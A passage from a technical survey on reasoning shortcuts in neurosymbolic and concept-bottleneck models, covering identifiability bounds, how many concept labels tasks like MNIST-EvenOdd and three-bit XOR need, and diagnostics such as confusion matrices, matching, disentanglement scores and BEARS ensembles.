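For an unrestricted extractor, the answer is usually discouraging. The 2026 overview summarises a 2024 result by Yang and colleagues that uses the "knowledge complexity" of a task, the average number of concept combinations that the correct label rules out. If the four stop-or-go scenes are equally common, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, for an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The maximum would be 3. Whenever the value is below the maximum, some extractor has zero label loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss. (The concept loss can be infinite because it is logarithmic, and the extractor may give the correct combination a probability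 of zero.)

Factorised extractors allow better guarantees. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, study a single classifier applied to M images and a known rule that combines its M outputs into a label. They call a rule M-unambiguous if M copies of one value always give a different label from M copies of any other value. Sums and products meet this condition; for example, 3 + 3 differs from 8 + 8. Two-bit XOR does not, because 00 and 11 have the same label. The parity of a sum also fails, because two equal digits always have an even sum.

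If the rule is M-unambiguous, the concept error is at most proportional to the M-th root of the label error. A short calculation for two digits shows why. Suppose a fraction p of all images are 3s that the classifier reads as 8s. With probability p², both images in a pair are such 3s, and the model predicts 16 instead of 6. Ten digits allow 90 kinds of confusion. If the total digit error is R, the label error r is smallest when R is spread evenly over all 90, which gives r ≥ 90 × (R/90)² = R²/90. Therefore

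R ≤ √(90r).

With a label error of 1%, this bound is 95%, which is practically no guarantee. Even with a label error of 0.01%, it is 9.5%.

Sums allow a much tighter bound, because misreading exactly one digit always changes the sum. A model misreads exactly one digit with probability 2R(1 − R), which therefore can't exceed r. For r = 1%, the digit error must be either below about 0.5% or above 99.5%, and the first bound rules out the latter. So a model with 99% correct sums reads at least 99.4% of the digits correctly. Wang and colleagues prove the general version, in which the concept error is at most proportional to the label error. It doesn't cover products, since misreading a 7 next to a 0 doesn't change the label.

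The difference also affects how much data the guarantees require. Up to logarithmic factors, halving the permitted digit error doubles the number of training pairs required for sums and quadruples it for products.

If the rule isn't M-unambiguous, there may be no guarantee. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) restates the result for two-bit XOR, where a classifier can have no label errors and get every bit wrong. However, the condition covers every possible distribution of images, including one in which all images show the same digit, so a particular dataset can determine the concepts even when the rule fails the condition. For example, the difference g₁ − g₂ fails because it is zero for every pair of equal digits, but with all hundred pairs in the data, only the identity mapping fits. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) derives bounds that don't need the condition and apply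 to each concept value separately, which is useful when a model learns some digits much better than others.

These calculations assume that each training pair consists of two images drawn independently from the same collection, so any digit that occurs is sometimes paired with itself. MNIST-EvenOdd breaks this assumption, which is why it has 35 shortcuts even though addition is M-unambiguous. An engineer should check how the examples were put together before relying on such a bound.

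### Separating the objects

MNIST-Addition provides the two digits as separate images. In a photograph, a detector first has to find the objects, and the 2026 overview warns that predicted segmentations can introduce noise. If a detector misses 5% of objects, about 19% of scenes with four objects will lack at least one. The extractor never receives the missing object, so the correct rule gives the wrong label even when the concepts for the remaining objects are correct.

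A detector can also add concept supervision indirectly. For example, a pedestrian detector is trained on images in which people labeled pedestrians, so using it for the car's "pedestrian" concept brings in labels from another dataset. A detector that outlines objects without naming them avoids this but leaves the extractor more to learn.

As noted for Clevr, processing objects separately doesn't stop a network from mixing the colour and shape of a single object. According to the overview, this restriction also left some shortcuts on the Kandinsky task.

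Recent concept-based models apply the same idea to harder images, mostly without learning the concepts from task labels. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses a pretrained detector to propose boxes, discards those that are uncertain, overlapping or of unsuitable size, and passes the remaining crops and the whole image through one pretrained concept module. Training changes only the final linear layer, so the task labels can't cause shortcuts in the concepts or correct wrong concepts. The model outperformed ordinary concept bottleneck models on natural images, including a new benchmark whose ten classes are defined by logical rules about objects. The experiments measure task performance and don't test for reasoning shortcuts.

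One option in the paper for combining objects is to add up the concept values over all crops. A red cube with a blue ball then gives the same totals for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" as a blue cube with a red ball, so no inference layer could use those totals to apply a rule about red cubes. Listing the objects' concept values one after another preserves which color belongs to which shape, but the input to the inference layer grows with the number of objects.

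*Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) also separates the properties within each object. Its model uses slot attention, which divides an image's features among a fixed number of slots, ideally one per object. The model then splits each slot's code into blocks for properties such as colour and shape, with a separate prediction head for each block. It applies a reconstruction loss and a penalty on correlations between blocks to all the images.

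The names still come from concept labels, which cover 1% to 15% of the training images (about 700 to 10,000 of the 70,000 in CLEVR). The concept loss has at least eight times the weight of the reconstruction loss. A fixed symbolic program computes the task label afterwards, so here too the task labels do not influence the concepts. Tiwari and colleagues report task accuracy competitive with that of systems trained end to end.

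## Deciding which concepts to label

The number of concept labels a task needs depends on the shortcuts that remain after the engineer chooses the losses and the extractor. Three-bit XOR needs anywhere from zero to sixteen single-bit labels, depending on these choices. Concept labels act only on the extractor, so a model that learns its own inference layer can still fail on combinations missing from the training data, even if annotators label every training image.

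### Counting with some labels in place

Suppose annotators label the concepts in a set I for every combination in a set S. Marconato and colleagues show that a map fits these labels exactly when αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every g in S and every i in I. Together with the condition on the task labels, this gives

N is the number of maps α in A for which β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support, and αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every g in S and i in I.

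For three-bit XOR with an unrestricted extractor, four bit combinations share each parity. If annotators label all three bits for ν of the four combinations in each parity, each labelled row of the map has one option left and each unlabelled row still has four. That leaves 4^(4−ν) maps per parity, or (4−ν)! with a reconstruction loss. The total number of maps is the square of the number per parity.

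| Labelled combinations per parity | Maps without reconstruction | Maps with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With one labelled combination per parity, reconstruction removes 99% of the remaining maps, but it saves annotators from having to label just two of the eight combinations. A large drop in the number of maps can therefore save little annotation work.

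However, annotators can label individual bits instead of whole combinations. Knowing the parity leaves four possible combinations. Labeling one bit reduces these to two, and labeling a second leaves only one. Without reconstruction, each of the eight rows needs two bit labels, for a total of sixteen.

With reconstruction, eight well-chosen bits are enough. Four of them cover the even-parity combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110. Labelling the first two bits of 000 fixes that combination. Labelling the first bit of 011 then leaves only 000 and 011, and 000 is already taken. The second bit of 101 works the same way, and 110 gets the only value left. The odd-parity combinations also need four bits.

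| Extractor for three-bit XOR | Maps before labelling | Fewest single-bit labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 65,536 | 16 |
| Unrestricted, with reconstruction | 576 | 8 |
| Separate network for each position | 4 | 2 |
| One shared network | 1 | 0 |

It therefore makes sense to restrict the extractor before paying for labels. Marconato and colleagues note in the 2026 overview that a sufficiently flexible extractor can fit the labels on every annotated combination and get the others wrong, so in the worst case annotators would have to cover all combinations. If the extractor processes each object separately, a label carries over to other combinations. For example, labelling a 4 next to a 6 also settles the 4 next to an 8.

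The formula also treats a combination as labelled only if the extractor reads all its images correctly. Labelling one image is enough only if the extractor generalises from it to other handwriting or weather, which depends on training and can't be determined by counting.

### Two digits, or ten

On MNIST-EvenOdd, each of the six possible readings of the even digits gives the 4 a different value, so labelling the 4 leaves only the correct one. Labelling the 9 does the same for the odd digits, and any other pair of one even and one odd digit would work as well. If the map must also be one-to-one, labelling either the 4 or the 9 is enough, because it rules out the even-odd swap. The trained models described earlier fell far short of learning the correct values, even with both digits labelled.

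For sums of two digits in general, each connected part of the graph of training pairs needs one labelled digit if it has no loop of odd length, and none otherwise.

Labeling only a few concepts is not enough when the rule is coarse. With the parity rule fixed and all digit pairs in the data, MNIST-SumParity requires labels for all ten digits, because the task labels never distinguish one even digit from another. Adding reconstruction reduces this to eight digits, four even and four odd.

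### Concept labels for driving scenes

The driving dataset BDD-OIA is used to test what concept labels do on real images. Its four actions are moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The fixed rule links the concepts to these actions and to each other. For example, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with several combinations of losses and compared the results with two other approaches. In the first, they trained an extractor on concept labels alone, froze it and used DeepProbLog only to derive the actions. The second was CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura that learns additional concepts without labels and predicts actions with a linear layer. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

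| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels improved DeepProbLog's concepts but made its actions somewhat worse. They also reduced the standard deviation of the concept score across runs from 6.2 to 0.1, so the random seed had almost no effect on that score. The frozen extractor's concept score was only 0.2 points lower, so the action labels added almost nothing to the concepts once concept labels were available. The action labels did improve the action score, from 64.8 to 68.2.

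Errors in the annotations probably explain part of the lower action score. In many frames where the car could turn left, the dataset marks the concepts required for turning left as absent. Under the fixed rule, a model that learns these annotations will predict that the car can't turn left. Concept labels also did not prevent concept collapse for this action. More labels of the same quality would not help, but an engineer can find such conflicts before training by applying the rule to the annotations and comparing the result with the action labels.

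CBM-AUC scored better on both measures than DeepProbLog with concept labels. But its additional concepts let it predict an action without using the 21 named ones, so a user who reads only the named concepts may not find the reason for a decision.

### Labels for a learned inference layer

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the limits of concept labels on a biased version of MNIST-SumParity. The training pairs were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, and the test pairs were all even-odd, a combination absent from training. They used two kinds of supervision to train a concept bottleneck model, which had to learn the parity rule. They trained the extractor on digit labels, and they trained the inference layer to output the correct parity from the true digits.

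| Digit labels | Layer supervision | Label F1, seen pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs | Layer F1, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

All the unseen pairs have an odd sum, so a score of 0.01 means the model almost always answered "even". The paper describes a joint reasoning shortcut that behaves this way. The extractor again reduces each digit to its parity, 0 or 1, and the layer subtracts the second value from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two digits of the same parity and 1 for an odd-even pair, but it gives −1 for an even-odd pair, which the layer doesn't classify as odd.

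Full digit labels remove this shortcut but leave the layer underdetermined. A table for two digits has 100 entries, and the training pairs cover 75 of them. The other 25 can each take either value, so even if every digit is recognized correctly, 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million different tables fit the data. Labelling more digits in images of the same pairs doesn't rule out any of these tables.

Supervising the layer as well raised the label score on unseen pairs from 0.40 to 0.97. The layer had a separate weight for each pair of digits, so supervision on some pairs couldn't have set the weights for the others. The supervision therefore probably included even-odd pairs. Such supervision can be easy to provide, because it needs no images. An expert who can't state a general rule may still be able to give the label for a particular combination of concepts.

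Restricting the layer could achieve the same here. If the layer must give (a, b) and (b, a) the same label, every even-odd entry equals an odd-even entry that occurs in training, so no entry remains free.

The last layer's score is hard to interpret. When Bortolotti and colleagues fed the true digits into the layer, it scored 0.69 (standard deviation 0.27), although the complete model scored 0.97 on the same pairs. They conclude that the layer still lacks the intended semantics. But the layer's score also depends on matching the learned values to the true digits, so errors in that matching could also have contributed to the low score.

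### One labelled image per concept

Prototypes extend a few labels to many images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the prototype for a digit is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The model assigns a new image x to digit c with a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the embedding of x to the prototype for c. If the squared distances to the prototypes for the digits 3 and 8 are 1 and 3 respectively, digit 3 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as digit 8.

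According to the 2026 overview, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that one labelled prototype per concept can reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept supervision. The proof assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster in the embedding space. If images of 4s and 9s overlap there, one prototype of each digit isn't enough to determine which images are 4s and which are 9s.

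*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search for digits that fit the label. Its method, Soft-PNet, starts from one labelled image per digit and altered copies of that image. For each training pair, it keeps several candidate readings with the correct sum and weights them by their probability under the prototypes. Suppose the sum is 10 and the candidates are (2,8) and (3,7), with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01. At a temperature of 1, (2,8) gets 97% of the weight, and training moves the digit predictions towards it. A random search step replaces candidates as training continues.

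The table gives average digit accuracy over ten runs. Soft grounding, an earlier method by Li and colleagues, searches for candidates without prototypes. The other baseline combines prototypes with the semantic loss, following Andolfi and Giunchiglia.

| Method | MNIST-EvenOdd | Visual Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding, no prototypes | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 31.8 ± 16.0 |
| Prototypes with semantic loss | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 98.8 ± 0.3 |
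| Soft-PNet | 96.4 ± 6.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |

The benefit of the prototypes is clearest in Visual Sudoku, where each example is a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits labelled as valid or invalid. Renaming the four digits never changes whether a board is valid, so the labels alone cannot determine which digit is which. A random renaming gets one digit in four right on average. Soft grounding identified the digits about as accurately as that, yet still classified 76% of the boards correctly.

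Many of the soft-grounding runs on MNIST-EvenOdd probably didn't fit the training sums, though Galván-López and colleagues attribute the method's low score to shortcuts. A shared classifier that fits all the sums classifies either all or none of the even digits correctly, and likewise for the odd digits. Each run should then score about 0%, 50% or 100%, which is difficult to reconcile with a mean of 27% and a standard deviation of 11 points.

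The paper also tests Soft-PNet without its labelled anchors on Visual Sudoku, where digit accuracy fell only to 90%. A model without any digit labels could reach that level only by luck, so this variant probably still used the labelled images elsewhere in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works without labelled images.

Ten labelled images are more than the two digits that the count for MNIST-EvenOdd requires, but far fewer than dense concept supervision uses. Real scenes are harder to cover this way because one image contains many concepts and a pedestrian can look very different from one frame to the next. The 2026 overview lists prototypes as preventing shortcuts on its arithmetic, Kandinsky and Clevr tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

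### Pairs of images

Annotators can also compare images without naming what they contain. In 2020, Locatello and others published a method that learns from pairs of images that share some factors. Marconato and colleagues suggest using such pairs when the extractor can't have a separate network for each concept, but they warn that the formal guarantees may not hold.

The XOR task shows the most that pairs can determine. Suppose training includes a pair for every two combinations that differ in exactly one bit, and the model's outputs for each pair must also differ in exactly one bit. With a perfect reconstruction loss, only the 48 maps that reorder or flip the three bits satisfy this condition, and 24 of them preserve parity. The pairs thus reduce the 576 maps allowed by labels and reconstruction to these 24, which keep the bits separate. Without reconstruction, the extractor could still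 output 000 for every even combination and 001 for every odd one, because combinations that differ in one bit always have different parities.

A learned inference layer only needs the bits to be separate. A fixed rule also needs them in the right order and with the right values. With the pairs, this takes three labelled combinations, such as 000, 001 and 010, rather than six. If annotators also record which bit changed, only four maps remain, and one labelled combination is enough.

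Consecutive dashcam frames might be an easy source of pairs. They are less useful when concepts tend to change together, as when pedestrians start to cross as soon as the light turns red.

GlanceNets, the β-VAEs with concept labels described earlier, combine a few labelled examples with an objective that also applies to unlabelled images. Their advantage over concept bottleneck models suggests that this combination can make better use of the same labels, but labels are still needed to name the concepts.

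### Labels from foundation models

A large pretrained model can label concepts much more cheaply than people can, but its errors become part of the training signal. According to the 2026 overview, these labels can add substantial noise (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025), and such models make errors on even basic concepts (Wüst and colleagues, 2025). Bortolotti and colleagues warn that wrong labels can themselves cause joint reasoning shortcuts. These papers predate the newest models, so an engineer should measure a current model's error rate on a small sample labelled by people.

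The kind of labelling error matters as well as the rate. If a labelling model misses 5% of pedestrians at random, an extractor trained on enough images can still learn to recognise pedestrians, but if the labelling model misses every pedestrian at night, the extractor learns to miss them too.

When the rule is known, the engineer can use the task labels to find some of these errors. Suppose a labelling model gets each XOR bit wrong independently with 5% probability. About 14% of its three-bit labels then contain an error. A single wrong bit changes the parity, so the engineer can discard every example whose labelled bits have a parity that doesn't match the task label. Only 0.8% of the remaining examples contain an error.

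This filter cannot detect errors that preserve the task label. If the labelling model outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian is present, the rule still gives "stop". The same confusions cause reasoning shortcuts, so human checks are most useful for catching them.

### Choosing the next label

To choose labels one at a time, an engineer can list the remaining maps, find the concepts on which they differ, and count how many maps each possible label would leave. The engineer then adds the most useful label as a constraint and counts the remaining maps again. The table applies this procedure to the car that stops for red lights and pedestrians, with an unrestricted extractor.

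| Label added | Maps left | Maps left with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 |
| Scene with only a red light: no pedestrian | 9 | 2 |
| Scene with only a pedestrian: no red light | 3 | 1 |
| Scene with both: red light | 2 | 1 |
| Scene with both: pedestrian | 1 | 1 |

The most useful labels here record what is absent. In the scene with only a red light, the label "no pedestrian" leaves nine maps, while "red light" would leave 18 because the extractor could still also report a pedestrian. Even if annotators marked every object that is present, four maps would remain if training treated the blanks as unknown.

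Recounting the remaining maps after each label prevents wasted labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd, 30 of the 36 maps misread any given digit, so the first count gives no reason to label one digit before another. Once annotators have labelled the 4, the six remaining maps read every even digit correctly. Labelling the 8 next would rule out no more maps, but labelling the 9 would leave only the correct one.

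Takemura and colleagues' repair procedure also alternates between solving and labelling, but it fixes any output where it finds an error. Starting by comparing the possible labels takes more solver calls but can reduce the annotation needed. When there are too many maps to list, the engineer can compare labels on a sample of the solver's solutions, although the sample may miss rare confusions.

Disagreement between trained models can also help decide which concepts to label. BEARS trains several extractors that all fit the labels but are encouraged to learn different concepts, and it averages their predictions. The average is uncertain where the extractors disagree, so annotators label those concepts first. The 2026 overview reports that this took fewer concept labels than relying on the uncertainty of a single model, which is often confident about wrong concepts. Five to ten extractors were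 enough in practice.

The engineer doesn't always need to keep labelling until only one map is left. In the stop-or-go task, labelling only the "pedestrian" concept in the three "stop" scenes leaves the same four maps as adding the ambulance's task. These maps' errors don't affect either vehicle's decisions, so neither vehicle needs more labels under its current rule.

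## Testing a trained model for shortcuts

Suppose a digit classifier trained on MNIST-EvenOdd has learned the even-odd swap, which adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the others. The classifier misclassifies every digit, but the model still gets every sum in the test set right because the test set contains the same digit pairs as the training set. The model's decoder can rebuild every image because each digit still maps to a different value. The classifier also uses all ten values, so there is no concept collapse.

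High label accuracy, low reconstruction error and zero collapse are therefore no evidence that a model has recovered its concepts. They are still worth computing because a bad result on any of them means there is a problem. One annotated digit is enough to reveal the swap, as long as the engineer doesn't dismiss it as a harmless renaming.

### Comparing concepts with annotations

A confusion matrix counts how often the extractor predicts each concept value for each true value. The example below is for a made-up MNIST-SumParity model, with only the digits 0 to 3 and ten annotated images of each.

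| True digit | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The model always assigns even values to even digits and odd values to odd digits, so it predicts the parity of every sum correctly. But it assigns the correct value to only 11 of the 40 images (those on the diagonal), a digit accuracy of 27.5%.

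The F1 score for a digit is twice its diagonal count divided by the sum of its row and column totals. That gives 20/30 ≈ 0.67 for the digit 3, 2/21 ≈ 0.10 for the digit 0, and zero for the other two, for an average of 0.19. F1 is more useful than accuracy when a concept is rare. If 1% of frames contain a pedestrian, a "pedestrian" output that never turns on is 99% accurate but has an F1 score of zero.

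Matching finds the renaming of values that gives the model the highest accuracy. The Hungarian algorithm takes the table of counts and finds the one-to-one assignment with the largest total, without trying every possibility (24 here, but 3.6 million for ten digits). In this example, it assigns value 2 to the digit 0, which accounts for nine images, and value 0 to the digit 2, which accounts for ten. Value 3 is the best match for both 1 and 3, but it can be assigned to only one of them. The other gets value 1, which the extractor never uses. After matching, 29 of the 40 images count as correct, an accuracy of 72.5%, and the average F1 score is 0.64.

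The right accuracy to report depends on the inference layer. If the model learned its own parity table, its values have no fixed names, and exchanging 0 and 2 does no harm. The matched score of 72.5% is then fair, and the remaining loss comes almost entirely from merging 1 and 3. If a programmer supplied the parity rule, the value 2 should mean the digit 2, and matching hides 19 misread images. Those errors would matter if someone used the same extractor for addition, where two zeros would usually add up to 4. For the even-odd swap, matching hides every error, raising digit accuracy from 0% to 100%. Engineers should therefore score the matrix without matching when the knowledge is given.

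Matched scores are also too high on small samples, because the algorithm picks the best assignment for those particular images. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, matched accuracy can't fall below 50%, even if the output is random. It is safer to choose the matching on half of the annotated images and score the model on the other half. With several concepts, the engineer first has to match outputs to concepts, then match values within each pair.

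The collapse score is

1 − p/m,

where m is the number of possible values and p is the number of columns with at least one image. The example has a collapse of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A single image with value 1 would reduce this to zero, although 1 and 3 would still be merged.

Computing collapse separately for each concept can also miss it. If an XOR extractor outputs only 000 and 111, as in the entropy example, each bit still takes both values, so its collapse is zero. Over all eight combinations, the collapse is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

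A learned inference layer needs its own score. Let m(g) be the true concepts g translated into learned values by the matching. The layer score is the share of combinations g for which

β(m(g)) = β*(g).

In the example, the layer works for the nine digit pairs that don't contain the digit assigned to the unused value 1. The other seven pairs lead to table entries that training never used. If half of those happen to be right, the score is about 78%. It helps to report used and unused entries separately, since errors in the unused ones don't show how well the layer learned from its training data.

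### Two disentanglement scores

Papers on disentanglement usually report scores that ignore names altogether. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much better the best learned variable identifies a concept than the second best does:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; gₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; gₖ)] / H(gₖ).

Here K is the number of true concepts, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the learned variables with the most and second most information about concept gₖ. Dividing by the entropy H(gₖ) keeps the score between 0 and 1.

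DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, an engineer trains a predictor, such as a set of decision trees, to recover each true concept from all the learned variables, and records how important variable i is for concept j. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of variable i's total importance that goes to concept j. The disentanglement of variable i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

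which is 1 if the variable serves one concept and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall score weights each variable by its total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each concept across the variables, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

The stop-or-go task, with its four scenes equally common, shows how far the two scores can disagree.

| What the learned variables contain | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
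|---|---|---|
| Red light; pedestrian | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian; red light | 1 | 1 |
| Red light or pedestrian; nothing | 0.31 | 0 |
| Number of the scene, 1 to 4; nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Red light; pedestrian; red light again | 0.5 | 1 |

Neither MIG nor DCI disentanglement can detect the swap in the second row, which makes the ambulance dangerous. MIG gives a full score to a variable that stores everything, because no other variable holds the same information. DCI disentanglement does not penalise a variable that duplicates another. Both can also miss information hidden in small differences between outputs, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed with their constructed code.

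Correlation between concepts also lowers MIG, so a low MIG on correlated data is no reason to reject a model. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a single digit has an entropy of 3.25 bits, and the other digit in the pair provides 2.5 bits of information about it. Even a perfect extractor therefore has a MIG of only (3.25 − 2.5)/3.25 ≈ 0.23, the same as the even-odd swap.

### Unseen combinations

Labels alone can expose a shortcut if the test includes combinations that the training data lacked. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half. The training sums in this dataset are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. On these pairs, all three systems got at least 90% of the sums right but read only about 43% of the digits correctly. On the other pairs of digits from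 0 to 4, digit accuracy stayed at about 40%, but label accuracy fell to barely above zero.

The drop follows from the equations. If one classifier reads both images, the training sums force it to read 0 and 1 correctly. Any shortcut must misread 2 by some amount, and 3 and 4 by the same amount in the other direction. Ignoring order, there are 11 unseen pairs, and only 1 + 1 still has the right sum. The other ten each contain at least one misread digit, and their errors don't cancel.

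Other shortcuts do better. The even-odd swap gets the sum right whenever exactly one digit is below 5, which is true of 34 of the 84 pairs missing from MNIST-EvenOdd. Testing only pairs such as 1 + 8 would not reveal this shortcut, but testing 0 + 2 would, because the model would answer 12 instead of 2. It is therefore useful to list the maps that fit the training labels and choose test pairs on which they predict different sums.

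This test can't be used on the stop-or-go task, because the training set already contains all four scenes. It can also mislead if the model learned its inference layer, since a failure on new combinations may then come from that layer. This happened on the biased version of SumParity, even when the model had full digit labels.

### A second use of the same concepts

When no combinations are missing, engineers can freeze the extractor and apply a different rule to its concepts. For example, the ambulance rule fails when applied to the car's concepts in scenes with a pedestrian, although the car's own decisions are perfect there.

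Multiplication is a good test for the even-odd swap. The model turns 0 × 6 into 5 × 1 and 4 × 8 into 9 × 3, and it gets the product wrong for all 16 training pairs. Asking whether the first digit is larger also exposes the swap in every training pair, because one digit is always below 5 and the other is 5 or higher, and the swap reverses their order. This test takes less annotation, since annotators give one yes-or-no answer per pair instead of naming two digits.

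A second task would supply the same kind of labels in training, but a test needs far fewer. If 60 randomly chosen examples show no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the true error rate on such examples is below 5%.

Passing the test is evidence only about the distinctions that the new rule requires. The ambulance test, for instance, would miss wrong "red light" outputs in scenes with a pedestrian. If the model learned its inference layer, the engineer has to match the model's concept values to the true ones before the test, because the new rule refers to the concepts by name.

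### Comparing and exchanging trained models

Comparing the concepts of several trained models needs no extra labels, but as Marconato and colleagues note in the 2026 overview, models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose labels and reconstruction leave only the identity and the even-odd swap, and each training run is equally likely to reach either. Five models would then all agree with probability 1/16, and in half of those cases they would all be wrong. In practice, the risk of agreeing on a wrong solution may be higher, because training often converges to the same collapsed solution.

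Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, go further and exchange parts between models. They combine the extractor of model b with the inference layer of model a and measure the swap drop,

Δ = Acc(a's extractor, a's layer) − Acc(b's extractor, a's layer).

They also report retention, the second accuracy divided by the first. If both models use the concepts the same way, the drop should be close to zero.

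The test is useful only for learned layers. When every model uses the same fixed rule, putting b's extractor into model a produces model b. An extractor with the even-odd swap would then work perfectly in a model that had learned the correct digits, so the engineer has to compare the concepts directly.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried the exchange on simple synthetic images, each showing one shape with a colour, a size and a position. Ten yes-or-no concepts describe these properties, and the label is one of five classes based on shape and colour. They trained five models jointly on labels and concepts and varied the weight of the concept labels. The table gives average percentages.

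| Weight of concept labels | Label accuracy, own layer | Label accuracy, another model's layer | Concept outputs that match the annotations | Label accuracy of the layer on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |

The accuracies in the first column hardly change, but the exchange lowers those in the second to about 20%, the level expected from guessing. The concepts are as bad as this drop suggests. Every image has exactly four of the ten concepts, so an extractor that always answered "absent" would match 60% of the annotations.

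However, a failed exchange doesn't always mean the concepts are wrong. With weak concept labels, one model may use a high output for "red" and another a low one, so each could have the intended semantics with its own layer and still fail with the other's. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suspect that each seed learned its own permutation of the concepts, which would explain why a few exchanged pairs worked by chance (the standard deviation at the lowest weight was 24.5 points). Matching the two extractors' outputs on a shared set of images before the exchange needs no annotation and would distinguish renamed concepts from mixed ones.

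A successful exchange can also mislead, because both models may have learned the same shortcut. The same researchers trained an extractor with five inference layers at once, randomly hiding some concepts from each layer, so that the extractor couldn't adapt to just one layer. At a weight of 0.1, this raised the accuracy after an exchange from 26.1% to 48.6%. But the concepts matched only 62.3% of the annotations, up from 56.6% and still close to the result for an extractor that always answers "absent".

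On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, models trained with full concept labels passed easily. Exchanging parts lowered their accuracy over 200 species by only 0.49 points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. In another test, shuffling the concepts before giving their true values to a layer reduced its accuracy from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, which is chance. The layer therefore does not merely count how many concepts are present.

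### Making the model uncertain

If shortcuts remain despite all the labels and restrictions that are practical to add, the model's probabilities can at least show which concepts are ambiguous. A model that assigns "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each is no better at distinguishing them than an overconfident model, but a user can see that neither output is reliable.

An engineer can measure this with an ensemble by computing, for each concept, the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their separate predictions. The difference is large when the models are individually confident but disagree. For one of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's photographs, five models put the probability that the bird had grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The difference is 0.47, out of a maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the model got the species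 wrong.

Ordinary models trained on labels are rarely this uncertain. Marconato and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in every digit but reads 45% of them correctly has an error of 0.5. Training several models with different seeds may not help, because they may all learn the same shortcut.

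BEARS, mentioned earlier as a way to choose labels, makes the models disagree on purpose. It trains the extractors one after another, and extractor t maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄(c | x)) + γ₂ H(p_t(c | x)).

The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards concepts that differ from those of the earlier extractors, using p̄, the average concept prediction of extractors 1 to t. Because p̄ includes the new extractor with a share of 1/t, this term can't exceed log t, so the reward for disagreement can't grow without limit while the labels get worse. The third term rewards uncertainty in the new extractor's own concept predictions, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights.

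Extractors that fit the labels can differ only on concepts that the labels do not determine. The table gives the calibration error for the digits on MNIST-Half, averaged over five seeds.

| System | Seen pairs: alone / ordinary ensemble / BEARS | Unseen pairs: alone / ordinary ensemble / BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.87 / 0.77 / 0.38 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.78 / 0.37 |
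| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.32 |

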